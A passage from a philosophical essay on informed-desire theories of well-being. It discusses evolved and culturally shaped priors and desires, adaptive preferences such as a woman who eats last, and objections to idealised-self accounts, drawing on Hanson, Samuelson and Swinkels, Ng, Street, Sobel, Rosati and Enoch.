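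Hanson suggests that people might think humans would have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment. In that case, everyone might have started out by putting the risk of surgery at 40 per cent instead of 30. Prehistoric predators don't affect the danger of a modern operation, so the corollary requires the two priors to agree about it. They don't, so the shared fear of surgery fails that requirement, just as the inherited difference did in the sisters' case.

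Hanson's remark is compatible with his corollary if we apply both to one subject at a time. If people are more afraid of snakes because snakes killed more of their ancestors, their prior varies with the real danger, and the corollary allows that. It doesn't allow extra fear that reflects only how harmful a mistake would have been, or fear of predators that has spread to surgeons. Either way, this doesn't affect Hanson's own conclusion that people should share the same prior, because they can share one that is badly wrong.

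We can judge customs in the same way. Bitter manioc, a root that some Amazonian peoples eat, contains enough cyanide to poison them slowly. The Tukanoans of Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the fibre for two days before baking it. A woman might see no reason for the wait except that her elders believe in it. She would still be unwise to skip it, since the custom probably lasted because it kept people healthy. False beliefs about the afterlife aren't tested in this way, because they don't make anybody ill.

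Readers who discussed Hanson's argument online disagreed about whether adopting the average belief of the species would help. Averaging removes some random error but leaves any error that everyone shares. If the true death rate is 5 per cent, the sisters' estimates of 30 and 10 per cent are too high by 25 and 5 points, and their average, 20 per cent, is too high by 15. The mean of their squared errors is 0.0325, and the squared error of the average is 0.0225, so a sister who didn't know which of them was nearer the truth could expect a smaller squared error by using the average. But the average is still too high because both sisters were too pessimistic.

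### What should replace a doubtful prior?

Wei Dai complains that Hanson's paper offers no way to become pre-rational. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, by Abram Demski, retells Dai's main example. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two times in three or one time in three. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to believe that the programmer's toss was connected with later tosses, but it knows that there is no connection.

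Consulting its own probabilities won't help the robot. A robot with the two-thirds prior thinks the chance of heads would still have been two thirds if the programmer had given it the one-third prior. It therefore concludes that two thirds is right and that one third would have been a mistake. A robot with the one-third prior would conclude the opposite.

In *Reflections on Prerationality*, Wei Dai suggests that the two possible robots might both settle on one half, because their situations mirror each other. The sisters have no similar reason to settle on a particular figure. They would meet Hanson's condition equally well if both started at 10 per cent or both at 30 per cent, but they might accept surgery in the first case and refuse it in the second.

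Demski shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with the robot's position, but can't see why Hanson's condition should persuade it. The condition is stated in terms of a pre-prior, which the robot doesn't have. Demski does describe a machine that could correct itself if cosmic rays sometimes altered its beliefs. Its designers could arrange in advance for it to restore the old beliefs whenever it found evidence of a hit. This works only because the machine began with sensible beliefs about cosmic rays.

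Hanson replied that finding a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too hard, and that he was offering one more constraint on rational beliefs. Demski accepts that nobody should demand a complete method at the outset, but thinks it would count against the condition if no one ever found one. That seems fair, because a patient who learns only that her prior is defective doesn't yet know whether to have the operation.

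Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, denies that a biased origin is enough to discredit a prior. As Demski reports his view, justification has to stop somewhere, and no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps. The patient uses memory, logic and biology to conclude that evolution is a poor guide to surgery, but evolution also produced the brain she remembers and reasons with. If that origin alone were a reason to drop a belief, she would have to drop the beliefs that led her to doubt evolution's guidance.

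This is a good objection to throwing out every inherited belief at once, but people can still use some of their beliefs to criticise others. The patient with the Beta(300,700) prior believes that her grandmother knew of only two deaths, and that two deaths are much weaker evidence than a thousand operations. By her own standards, her prior is too strong. She might keep her estimate of 30 per cent and reduce the weight she gives it from 1,000 cases to some smaller number w. After the record of 5 deaths in 100, she will accept surgery if

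(0.3w + 5) ÷ (w + 100) < 0.2

which is true whenever w is below 150. So she doesn't have to know exactly how much her grandmother's stories were worth. Once she realises that they were worth fewer than 150 operations, the record that failed to move her is enough.

The patient who gives zero probability to every rate below 20 per cent can't make this correction by Bayes' rule and would have to replace her prior. If learning where that prior came from persuaded her to do so, she was probably never as certain as a probability of zero implies.

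The man who refuses blood could also come to doubt what he learned as a boy, but he has no record to turn to afterwards. Suppose his doubts lower his confidence that blood would keep him from his wife from 90 per cent to 5, and that seeing her again matters to him a hundred times as much as the years with his children. If he refuses, he loses those years, which we can count as 1 unit. If he accepts, he has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 units, an expected loss of 5, so he should still refuse. He would accept only if his probability fell below 1 per cent, and no available evidence could lower it that far.

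## What if evolution and culture shaped the desires as well?

Correcting a patient's beliefs about surgery doesn't change how strongly the patient wants to avoid dying. Evolution and culture may have shaped that aversion too. If people evolved a strong fear to make up for underestimating a danger, telling them the true risk without reducing the fear could make them far more cautious than before.

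### A liking that makes up for a mistake

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. It therefore seems odd that people want food, sex and safety for their own sake, rather than only as a means to having descendants. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels 2006) explains this with an economic model in which desires compensate for errors of belief.

A person in the model makes one decision. For example, she finds some food and can eat it or leave it, and she succeeds if she survives long enough to have children. Her chance of success is p if she eats and q if she doesn't. Both chances vary from one occasion to the next, and she can't observe either directly. She gets a noisy signal of each, such as the smell of the food or the weakness in her legs, and uses a single rule to turn every signal into an estimate, p′ for p and q′ for q.

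Success is worth 1 to her and failure 0. Eating is worth a further y whether or not she survives, so y measures how much she likes eating for its own sake. She eats if

y + p′ > q′

She has the best chance of success if she eats whenever p is greater than q. Samuelson and Swinkels ask which value of y brings her choices closest to this rule.

If she interprets her signals perfectly, the best value is zero. Whenever the two options look equally good to her, they are equally good on average, so a liking for food would only make her eat sometimes when she should not.

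In one of their examples, she always knows p, her chance of success if she eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her chance if she goes without food, q, is always one third, but her impression of it is random noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If y is zero, she succeeds half the time. When the options then look equally good to her, eating gives her an average chance of one half and going without gives her one third, so she goes hungry too readily. The best value of y is one third. A liking for food of that strength makes up for some of her ignorance by raising her success rate to about 52.5 per cent, but she would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time if she knew q.

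A liking for an act changes a person's choice only if she was close to undecided, so the best y depends on her errors in close cases, not on her average error. Suppose that when she thinks eating will raise her chance of success by t, it really raises it by 0.1 + 0.5t on average. If t is usually about 0.6, she tends to overestimate the benefit, which is really about 0.4 on average. But when she thinks eating will lower her chance by 0.2, eating really makes no difference on average. She therefore does best with a y of 0.2, which encourages her to eat more even though she usually overestimates the benefit. A person who makes mistakes can also do best with a y of zero if her errors cancel out in close cases, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that this would be a coincidence.

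Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust desires more easily than it can improve beliefs. A mutation can easily make people like carrots a little more, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would be vastly harder. People can't learn everything from experience either, since a famine may follow generations of plenty. Samuelson and Swinkels represent this difficulty in their model by making the agent use the same rule for every signal, even though some signals are more reliable than others.

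### Snakes, mushrooms and cashews

The same reasoning may explain why most people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose each trip across a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and a meal of poisonous mushrooms kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The meal is twice as deadly as the trip, but someone who wrongly thinks the mushrooms are safe will almost certainly survive the first meal, feel ill and stop eating them. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will notice nothing wrong on most trips and keep going back. After 1,000 trips, his chance of being alive is only about 37 per cent.

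Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution makes people especially afraid of dangers that are likely to kill them before they discover their mistake. To be useful, such a fear has to persist even when a person thinks he has good reason to feel safe. Everyday observation fits this idea, since many people stay afraid after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, but Samuelson and Swinkels offer no experiment to test it.

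Their model also creates a problem for economists who want to purify preferences. Someone who is content to leave cashews in the pantry may struggle to resist a bowl on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people may have evolved to feel worse about refusing food they can see, because our ancestors judged the value of eating less reliably than the dangers of a hunt. If they are right, the bowl changes what the person wants rather than how well she reasons. Better reasoning then wouldn't remove the temptation, even though an economist might dismiss the bowl's position as irrelevant to her true preference.

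Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that desires fill the gaps left by faulty predictions. But they object to a claim they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that how much people like an act is unrelated to how much it helps them reproduce. People may underestimate both the benefits of helpful acts and the harm done by others, in which case they would need to like the helpful acts and dislike the harmful ones. Korb and Brumley also think that feelings evolved before the ability to predict, when animals that enjoyed harmful acts would have died out.

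This is a good objection to the further claim, but Samuelson and Swinkels don't seem to make that claim. They write that acts with a large expected benefit will tend to have a large utility. Korb and Brumley support their case with simulated creatures that reproduce on a grid. The creatures' liking for an act came to correlate positively with reproduction in some conditions and negatively in others, though the average correlations were tiny, at about 0.012 in either direction. Korb and Brumley kept p and q fixed within each run. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, evolution could then simply favour the better act, so the simulation is not a close test of Samuelson and Swinkels's model. Whichever side is right about the correlation, both accept that a desire may be as strong as it is because a belief was wrong.

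### Correcting the belief and keeping the dread

An example with invented figures shows how this could affect an informed preference. Suppose a danger kills 4 per cent of the people who face it, but people sense a risk of only 1 per cent. Suppose also that each death means a loss of 100 units in descendants. The average loss from facing the danger is then 4 units, so selection favours people who face it only for a benefit worth more than 4. People who sense a risk of 1 per cent will behave this way if they dread death four times as much, as a loss of 400 units, because 1 per cent of 400 is also 4. Now suppose a woman with this dread learns the true risk.

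| | Risk she believes in | How bad death seems to her | Benefit she demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 1% | 400 | 4 |
| Belief corrected | 4% | 400 | 16 |
| Belief and dread corrected | 4% | 100 | 4 |

Harsanyi's model corrects her belief but not her dread, so her informed preference is to demand 16 units. She was cautious enough by evolution's standard while her belief was false, but correcting it makes her four times too cautious.

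The illustration multiplies her dread, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels add a fixed amount for the act itself. In their version, she might rate death as 100 units bad and facing the danger as a further 3. She would demand 4 units before the correction and 7 after it, so she would overreact for the same reason as in the illustration, but by less.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, present a related model in which natural selection adapts desires to lasting facts, such as the value of fatty food, while each person learns local facts, such as where the food is. They prove that, under certain conditions, someone will make the best use of both kinds of fact if she wants offspring and also has suitable desires for particular acts. If she knew the lasting facts, wanting offspring would be enough. A person who learned them and kept the extra desires would in effect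 count them twice. For example, people seem to like the smell of mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own. A woman who had a laboratory report on compatibility and also went by smell could give compatibility too much weight by evolution's standard.

A false belief could also compensate for a skewed desire. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) argues that natural selection may have favoured people who overestimate probabilities. If people sensed a risk of 8 per cent and dreaded death as a loss of only 50 units, they would demand the right benefit, and learning the true risk would make them too bold. Knowing that a belief is false therefore isn't enough to predict whether correcting it will bring someone closer to evolution's standard.

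But that standard may not match her own good. If a woman of 70 has no dependants and will have no more children, dying may not reduce the number of her descendants, but it could still be a great loss to her. If she considers the matter calmly and still wants 16 units before she faces the danger, how her dread arose does not show that she should accept 4.

A person might have a reason of her own to change a desire that evolution or culture shaped. Suppose she demands 16 units to face a 4 per cent risk of death from snakes but only 4 units for the same risk from mushrooms, although she expects the two deaths to be equally quick and painless. If she can find no difference that matters to her, she has a reason to make the two attitudes consistent, by fearing snakes less or mushrooms more. If she dreads every death equally, she has no such conflict.

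An unexplained feeling can also be evidence about the facts. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that pregnant women develop a distaste for some foods, and that people only recently discovered that these foods contain toxins that can cross the placenta. A woman who ignored her distaste because she knew of no reason to avoid the food would have made a mistake. By contrast, an urge to put on 20 pounds before winter is a poor guide for someone who lives near a supermarket. A fully informed adviser would already know about the toxins and the supermarket, but a real person trying to correct her own preferences may need to treat her feelings as clues.

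### Ng's argument for happiness

If natural selection gave us our desires because they helped our ancestors reproduce, satisfying them may not be good for us even when we have the facts right. The economist Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, accepts Harsanyi's reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones, but uses this point to argue that the same reasons support replacing informed preferences with happiness.

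A person's preferences can depart from her own happiness because she is ignorant, which Harsanyi already corrects for, or because she cares about other people's happiness for its own sake. Ng doesn't consider such concern for others irrational, but he thinks that adding up preferences that include it counts some people's happiness more than once. Suppose policy A would give a son 2 units of happiness and his father 7, and policy B would give the son 6 and the father 2. Policy A produces more happiness, by 9 units to 8. If the father's preferences give his son's happiness half as much weight as his own, the preference totals are 10 for A and 11 for B. Policy B has the higher total because the son's happiness is counted one and a half times. Ng would still count any happiness that the father gets from seeing his son happy.

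Ng calls every other departure from happiness irrational and traces much of this irrationality to evolution. Pleasure and pain usually steer people towards what is good for them, but natural selection also produced drives that can override them. Ng describes a man who knows that sex with many partners exposes him to AIDS, expects it to make him less happy overall, and seeks it anyway. More information won't change this preference, because he is already fully informed. Ng also thinks people care too little about the future, perhaps because other animals have so little capacity to plan for it. A young man he surveyed wouldn't save anything even at annual interest rates of hundreds of per cent, and agreed to save only when Ng offered an imaginary million dollars for each dollar saved.

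Harsanyi already discards compulsive preferences, such as a man's urge to wash his hands repeatedly. Ng asks why it would be good to cure this man but bad simply to deny him water. He thinks the difference is how each would affect the man's happiness. If that is Harsanyi's reason for discarding compulsions, he should also discard any other drive that makes people less happy. Ng concludes that we should count our welfare rather than the dictates of "the unfeeling genes". In the dread illustration, Ng would presumably measure the harm of the woman's death by the happiness she would lose, which might be neither 100 units nor 400.

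A preference theorist can reply that evolution shaped happiness as well. Ng describes pleasure and pain as rewards and penalties that promote reproduction. If this origin discredits a desire, it should also discredit a pleasure. Ng would answer that we can feel directly that enjoyment is good and suffering is bad, but that argument is separate from the evolutionary one. The facts about genes help explain why people's preferences can differ from what makes them happy, but they don't show which of the two matters.

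Ng's definition of irrationality also assumes too much. Harsanyi believes that some desires don't aim at pleasure, including the desires to accomplish something and to satisfy one's curiosity. Freud's preference for thinking clearly over relief from pain seems to be another. Unless thinking clearly made Freud or someone else happier, Ng has to call the choice irrational, even though Freud understood exactly what he was giving up.

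Ng's examples are more persuasive when the desire seems foolish anyway. He cites a newspaper report about a man in Tianjin who earned about 600 yuan a month and half-starved himself for over four months to buy a phone that cost more than 9,000 yuan. The man fainted while cycling from house to house to show it to his friends. But a preference theorist can say that the man would have preferred to keep his health and savings if he had thought carefully.

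The man who seeks risky sex is a harder case, because he has already thought about it. Harsanyi could treat him like the addict and go by the man's own judgement that he would be better off without the urge. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers another way to discount some drives, by distinguishing being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction matters to well-being, a drive that merely moves the man to act doesn't count. But his desire still counts if he finds the prospect of sex attractive, as he probably does. The distinction might also explain why the preferences of future computers without feelings wouldn't matter morally, which Ng thinks is clear.

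### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Ng's claim that we can directly feel the goodness of happiness raises the question of whether evolution would have made us good at detecting what is valuable. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that it would not, if value is independent of us. She is arguing against realism, which she defines as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

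Almost everyone thinks they have a reason to do what would help them survive. Natural selection strongly favoured this tendency, because animals with the opposite one would have run off cliffs and sought out predators. Street thinks that selection acted mainly on basic tendencies that we share with other animals, and that these tendencies then influenced our considered judgements. If we had evolved like social insects, we might regard our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.

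A realist has to explain how this history relates to the independent truths. If he says they are unrelated, he must accept that evolution has pushed our values around as wind and tide would push a boat bound for Bermuda. It would then be astonishing luck if most of our values were correct. Reflection wouldn't help, because we can criticise some of our values only by relying on others, which the same forces also shaped.

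The realist might say instead that our ancestors survived because they could recognise evaluative truths. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that a simpler one explains more. Valuing survival made our ancestors avoid cliffs and predators, so those who valued it left more descendants. Valuing survival would have had this effect whether or not survival was really good, so an independent truth about its value adds nothing to the explanation.

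Antirealists avoid the dilemma because they think that value depends on our attitudes. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she had one after testing all her evaluative judgements against each other. Evolution supplied many of the attitudes she starts with, but on this view there is no independent truth that they could fail to match. She can still be mistaken. For example, she may think that she has a reason to treat a stranger worse because he belongs to another group, and she is wrong if that judgement wouldn't survive the test.

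An evolved belief about surgery can be false because operations have a true death rate. An evolved wish to stay alive can be mistaken in the same way only if the value of staying alive doesn't depend on what anyone wants or would want. Theories that define a person's good as what she would want if she were informed deny that this value is independent. They can therefore accept that natural selection produced the wish to live and still give it weight. They can also give weight to the fourfold dread, as long as the woman would keep it after comparing it with everything else she cares about.

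Ng's view is more exposed to the dilemma if he means that happiness is good whatever anyone's attitudes are, since evolution would have led us to think so whether or not it was true. Street makes a similar argument about pain. If pain is a sensation that people could in principle enjoy, a drug might make a man with a broken leg enjoy it, and it is hard to believe that the sensation itself would still be bad for him. If instead nothing counts as pain unless the person is inclined to avoid it, the badness of pain depends partly on that inclination, which is an evaluative attitude. A realist can reply that he meant only that value is independent of what people judge, not that pain is independent of how they feel.

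Other philosophers defend realism more directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, evolution gave us a true belief by making us value survival, even though the belief's truth played no part. This would explain the match between our values and the truth, but it can't reassure someone who doubts that survival is good. T. M. Scanlon's version of realism doesn't rely on tracking, though *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that it faces a different form of the dilemma. Street presents her argument as conditional on an evolutionary account that she considers plausible in outline but speculative in detail.

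### Sour grapes and hardship

Street points out that any strong enough influence on our values would raise the same problem. Culture and hardship can change what people want within a lifetime, and the people they affect are often those for whom it matters most that a theory of welfare is correct.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's new preference must conclude that the fox loses nothing by not having the grapes. The fox's preference changes without his knowledge, which Elster contrasts with deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can get. It would probably change back if the grapes came within reach. A preference formed by trying both options would be less likely to reverse. This suggests testing whether people who have adapted to an illness or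 to a short life would change their preferences if they could have health or a longer life, but we often can't carry out that test.

In the fable, the fox comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct that belief. If he had stopped liking sweet things instead, he might have no false belief to correct.

Amartya Sen worries that people in lasting poverty learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so that a measure of welfare based on their desires understates their deprivation. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were a badly deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her working life. She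 earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, and she accepted this as how things were.

The widows may have been wrong about their health, and a medical examination could have shown them that. It is harder to know how more information would have affected Jayamma. She already knew what the men earned, and might have been resigned to the difference without thinking it fair.

### Would full information be enough?

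Suppose a woman eats after her husband and sons and often goes hungry. She may believe that women need very little food. If so, a nurse can correct her, and her preference will change, as it did for the patient who read the surgical record. She may also never have met a woman who lives differently. Facts might then not be enough. Like the monk who knew only his monastery, she might need something like time in another household before she could imagine eating with her family.

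She may instead know all this and eat last because her husband would throw her out if she didn't. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against assuming that deprived people who make such choices can't think for themselves. This woman wants food as much as anyone does and has chosen the better of two bad options, so her preference doesn't need correcting. To find out what she would like most, we would have to ask her about options she doesn't have.

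Information is least likely to help if the woman eats last because she thinks her hunger matters less than a man's. Anita Superson's *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) argues that the usual tests, which require full information and freedom from psychosis, fail to exclude desires like this. It adds a standard inspired by Kant, under which such desires are irrational for a person who appreciates her own equal worth. Nussbaum also looks beyond information, to a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as be healthy and adequately fed, and she gives desires only a supporting role.

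These standards give the answer most of us want, but they conflict with Heathwood's requirement that the conditions for idealising someone be value-neutral. If the ideal version of the woman must appreciate her equal worth, the theorist has answered a moral question on her behalf before asking what she wants.

The theorist could look for support in the woman's other attitudes. She might be angry if her daughter went hungry, or admire a neighbour who insists on a fair share. Her willingness to go hungry herself doesn't fit well with either attitude, so she has a reason to reconsider it. But she could also make her attitudes coherent by deciding that her daughter should eat last too.

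Donald Bruckner would judge the hungry woman's preference by whether she endorses it when she thinks it over. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), he argues that many preferences formed in response to limited options are fully rational and worth pursuing. For example, a nurse who couldn't afford to train as a doctor may have come to love nursing. Her preference is adaptive, but if she endorses it on reflection, it would be insulting to treat it as a defect. Bruckner's test is less convincing for the hungry woman, because the upbringing that taught her to eat last may also have taught her to approve of doing so.

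Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that don't support flourishing, and would probably change if she examined it or lived in better conditions. Flourishing is an outside standard, but the last condition is a prediction about the person that could turn out to be false. An aid worker could test this by helping a woman who eats last to earn her own income and discussing with her why she does so. She might then begin to eat with her family. If she understood everything and went on eating last, Nussbaum would still say she was missing something everyone should have. Someone who defines welfare by informed preference would have to accept that eating last was better for her.

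## Why should the wishes of an idealised self count for the actual person?

Suppose a theorist tells the woman who eats after her husband and sons that her fully informed self would want her to eat with them. She could ask why that self's wishes should matter, since it doesn't exist, would know more than any human being could learn, and might not share her loyalties. Theorists who define a person's good by informed desires need an answer, because on their view nothing more basic than those desires makes eating with the family better for her.

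### Can one mind know so many lives?

Simple examples show why a little information helps. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink what is in a glass, then learning that it is poison. He also imagines wanting to see a man hanged, until he learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused.

One fact is enough in each of these cases, but to rank all the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each would be like. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", which would take in every point of view the person would have in those lives.

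Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asks how an idealised self could learn what each of her possible lives would be like. She could read reports of the lives, but a report may not convey an experience to someone who has never had one like it. She could live them one after another and remember them all, but her memories of the early lives would distort her experience of the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers many kisses can't find out what another possible first kiss would have been like. Similarly, someone who remembers living in several cities can't experience a sheltered religious life the way a woman who has never known anything else does.

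She might instead lose her memory after each life and get all the memories back at the end. She would then experience each life afresh, but she would still have to compare them. Suppose she has been a nun, a soldier and a farmer, and in each life she thought that life the best. A vote among the three selves would be a tie, and if the final self decides, she judges from a fourth standpoint, that of someone who has just remembered all three lives.

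A defender can answer that memory makes such comparisons possible. An adult who no longer fears the dark can remember how frightening it was without becoming a child again. On Rosati's argument, this may not be enough, because how a fact strikes someone depends on her character, and she can't have every character at once. The same cliff can thrill a reckless climber and horrify a timid one. Someone who remembers both reactions still has her own temperament, which affects how much weight she gives each. Rosati therefore doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require.

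These arguments are weaker against ordinary comparisons. Our patient has to compare surgery with living with her disease, and she can learn a good deal about both without having been a nun. She can also know that a year among friends would be better for her than a year in a dungeon, even if she can't say exactly how much. But this isn't enough for a theorist who defines a person's good as what she would want if she knew everything. If nobody could know everything, he has to explain what her partial knowledge approximates.

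The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem for the actual person in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A woman who has never had a child can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and having one may change what she cares about. If nearly all parents like her say they are glad they had children, she has some reason to expect that she would be glad too. But people like her who stayed childless may be just as glad that they did. Each group judges by the values it has now, so their contentment doesn't show which values she should use to choose. An ideal adviser who knew what parenthood was like might know it only because parenthood had already changed what the adviser cared about.

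### Would the informed self still be relevantly like her?

Loeb thinks that a person's fully informed counterpart would be so different from her that it is hard to see how the counterpart's wishes, even those on her behalf, could matter to her good. This worry doesn't depend on whether the two are the same person. A patient has reason to listen to a good doctor even though he is a different person. But the doctor is trying to find out what is good for her, whereas on many of these theories the informed self's wishes are supposed to make something good for her.

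In his 1994 article, Sobel describes how a fully informed self might think the actual person would be better off dead. Some people think they would be better off dead than alive with severe brain damage, and the informed self might see the actual person's life in the same way, because it would be so much more limited than the informed self's own. The theory would then imply that the actual person was better off dead, however much she enjoyed her life.

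Railton's version seems designed to avoid this, because the adviser considers what he would want in the actual person's place. Sobel grants that this avoids confusing the interests of the two selves. However, a man who says he would rather die than live with brain damage is also saying what he wants for himself in that condition. He may be wrong about how it would feel, as healthy people often are about illness. A fully informed adviser would not make that mistake, because he would know that the actual person was happy. But the adviser might still think such a life not worth having, because his knowledge had changed what he valued.

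So Railton's version removes the factual error but not the possible contempt. Railton could require the adviser to wish the actual person well, but as Shemmer points out, that would make the definition circular. He could also require the adviser to keep all of the actual person's ultimate desires, including her desire to live. But then the adviser couldn't discover that she would benefit from something she had never thought of wanting, which was one of the main reasons for consulting the adviser. A fully informed mind might be fond of ordinary lives, as parents are of a baby's, but if her life is worth living, it seems odd that this should depend on a superior mind's fondness for it.

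Rosati also doubts that the informed self would have authority over the actual one. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Suppose a drinker hopes to become a sober and patient father. If we give him information and see how his present motives respond, we may get a better-informed drinker whose advice he has no wish to follow. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among his motives, so the informed self should have them too. This helps the drinker, whose ideal is clear, but it helps less if the ideal is itself a product of ignorance, as it might be for the woman who thinks a good wife eats last.

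Velleman found another difficulty in Brandt's requirement that people picture the facts vividly. The same facts can affect someone differently depending on how she represents them, and no representation is neutral. Our patient could think of the surgical record as 5 deaths in 100 or as 95 survivals, or she could picture one of the people who died. A perfect Bayesian would get the same probability from either figure, because each implies the other, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much the patient should dread such a death. If she dreads it more after picturing it than after reading about it, Brandt's method needs a rule about how much of each to do. Giving her every representation wouldn't remove the need for a rule, since she might be calm if she saw the figures last and terrified if she pictured a death last.

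### Why idealise at all?

Even if an informed self could be enough like the actual person, we would still need a reason to prefer its wishes to hers. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that theorists who ground value in our desires don't have a good one. Sobel retells his example of a watch. If we want to know the time, we have reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the watch will then be more likely to show the correct time. But if the time were simply whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and we would have no such reason to repair it.

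Enoch thinks that if some things are good for a person whatever she wants, information can improve her desires by helping her notice those things. On the theories discussed here, however, things are good for her only because she desires them, so it is unclear what is wrong with her present desires.

A theorist might answer that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch replies that many possible theories could give the same results, so a theory needs further support. David Lewis pointed instead to the fact that people who are unsure whether something is good often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they tacitly believe they are discovering a value that is already there. But he concedes that his argument doesn't defeat a theorist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. This is a large concession since, according to Sobel, Brandt, Lewis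 and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit.

Sobel has a more direct reply. Suppose a man longs to retire to a fishing village he once visited during a sunny week in June. He pictures warm evenings on the harbour, but for most of the year the village is wet, dark and nearly empty. Sobel would say that the man wants the village as he imagines it, not as it is. If his desires determine what is good for him, we need to know what he wants when he has the real village in mind.

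The relevant facts are about what living in the village would be like, and they don't include any independent fact about whether it is good for him. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. To give her an accurate impression of each flavour, the testers might make sure she is equally hungry for each one, have her clean her palate between spoonfuls and change the order. They don't need to assume that there is a flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel adds that a theorist trying to rig a theory to give the answers he already favoured would be unlikely to choose a fully informed self, because its wishes are so difficult to discover.

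Enoch also argues that the usual motive for these theories supports using actual desires instead of idealised ones. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that would appeal to her, and what she already wants seems most certain to do so. But Sobel points out that visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat, without feeling that the desires they will have after getting an answer belong to somebody else. An addict may feel that way about a craving he has now.

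Sobel's reply gives a good reason to tell the man about the village in winter. It doesn't by itself give a reason to make him calmer or more consistent, so it supports only part of what Harsanyi, Rawls and Smith require. Sobel also accepts that the reply supports an idealisation less the further its forecast falls short of perfect, and he had argued in 1994 that nobody could have a perfect forecast of every possible life. He still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he admits that serious objections remain.

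In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replied to Sobel and continued to object to theorists who let only some of our responses determine what is valuable. A critic can ask why accurate desires can make their objects good if inaccurate ones can't. Sobel can answer only that desires are what matter on this kind of view, and that an accurate desire is more truly a desire for the thing the person will get. This will probably satisfy people who already find the view attractive. That may be enough, since Enoch's charge was that they had no reason of their own to idealise.

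Dorsey thinks that both sides have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve. He argues that a theory on which a person's attitudes determine her good does need to idealise those attitudes, but mainly by making them coherent rather than, as is usual, fully informed. Roughly, if someone's attitudes conflict, it isn't yet clear what she values, and making them coherent gives her a definite point of view. This answers Enoch well, because the theorist idealises to find the person's own values, not to improve on them. But the man who longs for the village may already have coherent attitudes. Unless his other attitudes count against living somewhere cold and lonely, Dorsey's condition gives us no reason to consider what he would want after a winter there.

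### Which ideal self?

Other objections start from the fact that one person could have many idealised selves. For example, a sculptor with a tumour could have an operation that would give him ten more healthy years but take away the use of his hands. Without it, he will probably work for two more years and then die. He has always believed that a long life with a clear mind is better than a short one, and he has made most of his important choices accordingly. But his strongest feeling is that he doesn't want to live without sculpting. He knows all the facts, he has talked to sculptors who lost the use of their hands, and he is calm.

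He now sees that his principle conflicts with his feeling about sculpture. Under one reasonable procedure, he would keep whichever attitude fits best with his other choices and convictions, and so accept the operation. Under another, he would keep whichever attitude he holds most firmly after reflection, and so refuse. Neither procedure relies on a mistake about the facts or about logic. If his good is what he would want after idealisation, then his good depends on which procedure we use.

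We could ask the sculptor which procedure he prefers. He may be as undecided about this as he is about the operation, or he may choose the procedure that gives the answer he favours at the time. Even if he clearly prefers one procedure, that is only another preference, and it isn't obvious why it should overrule his feeling about sculpture.

If his actual preference between procedures could be mistaken, we can't correct it by asking which one he would choose if he were idealised, because we would first have to choose a procedure for idealising him. The first procedure produces a man who values long life and is grateful to have been saved from a rash decision, while the second produces a man who is equally grateful that he didn't betray his work. Each approves of the procedure that produced him. Brainwashing could pass this test too, since a man who has joined a cult may be very glad that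 somebody persuaded him.

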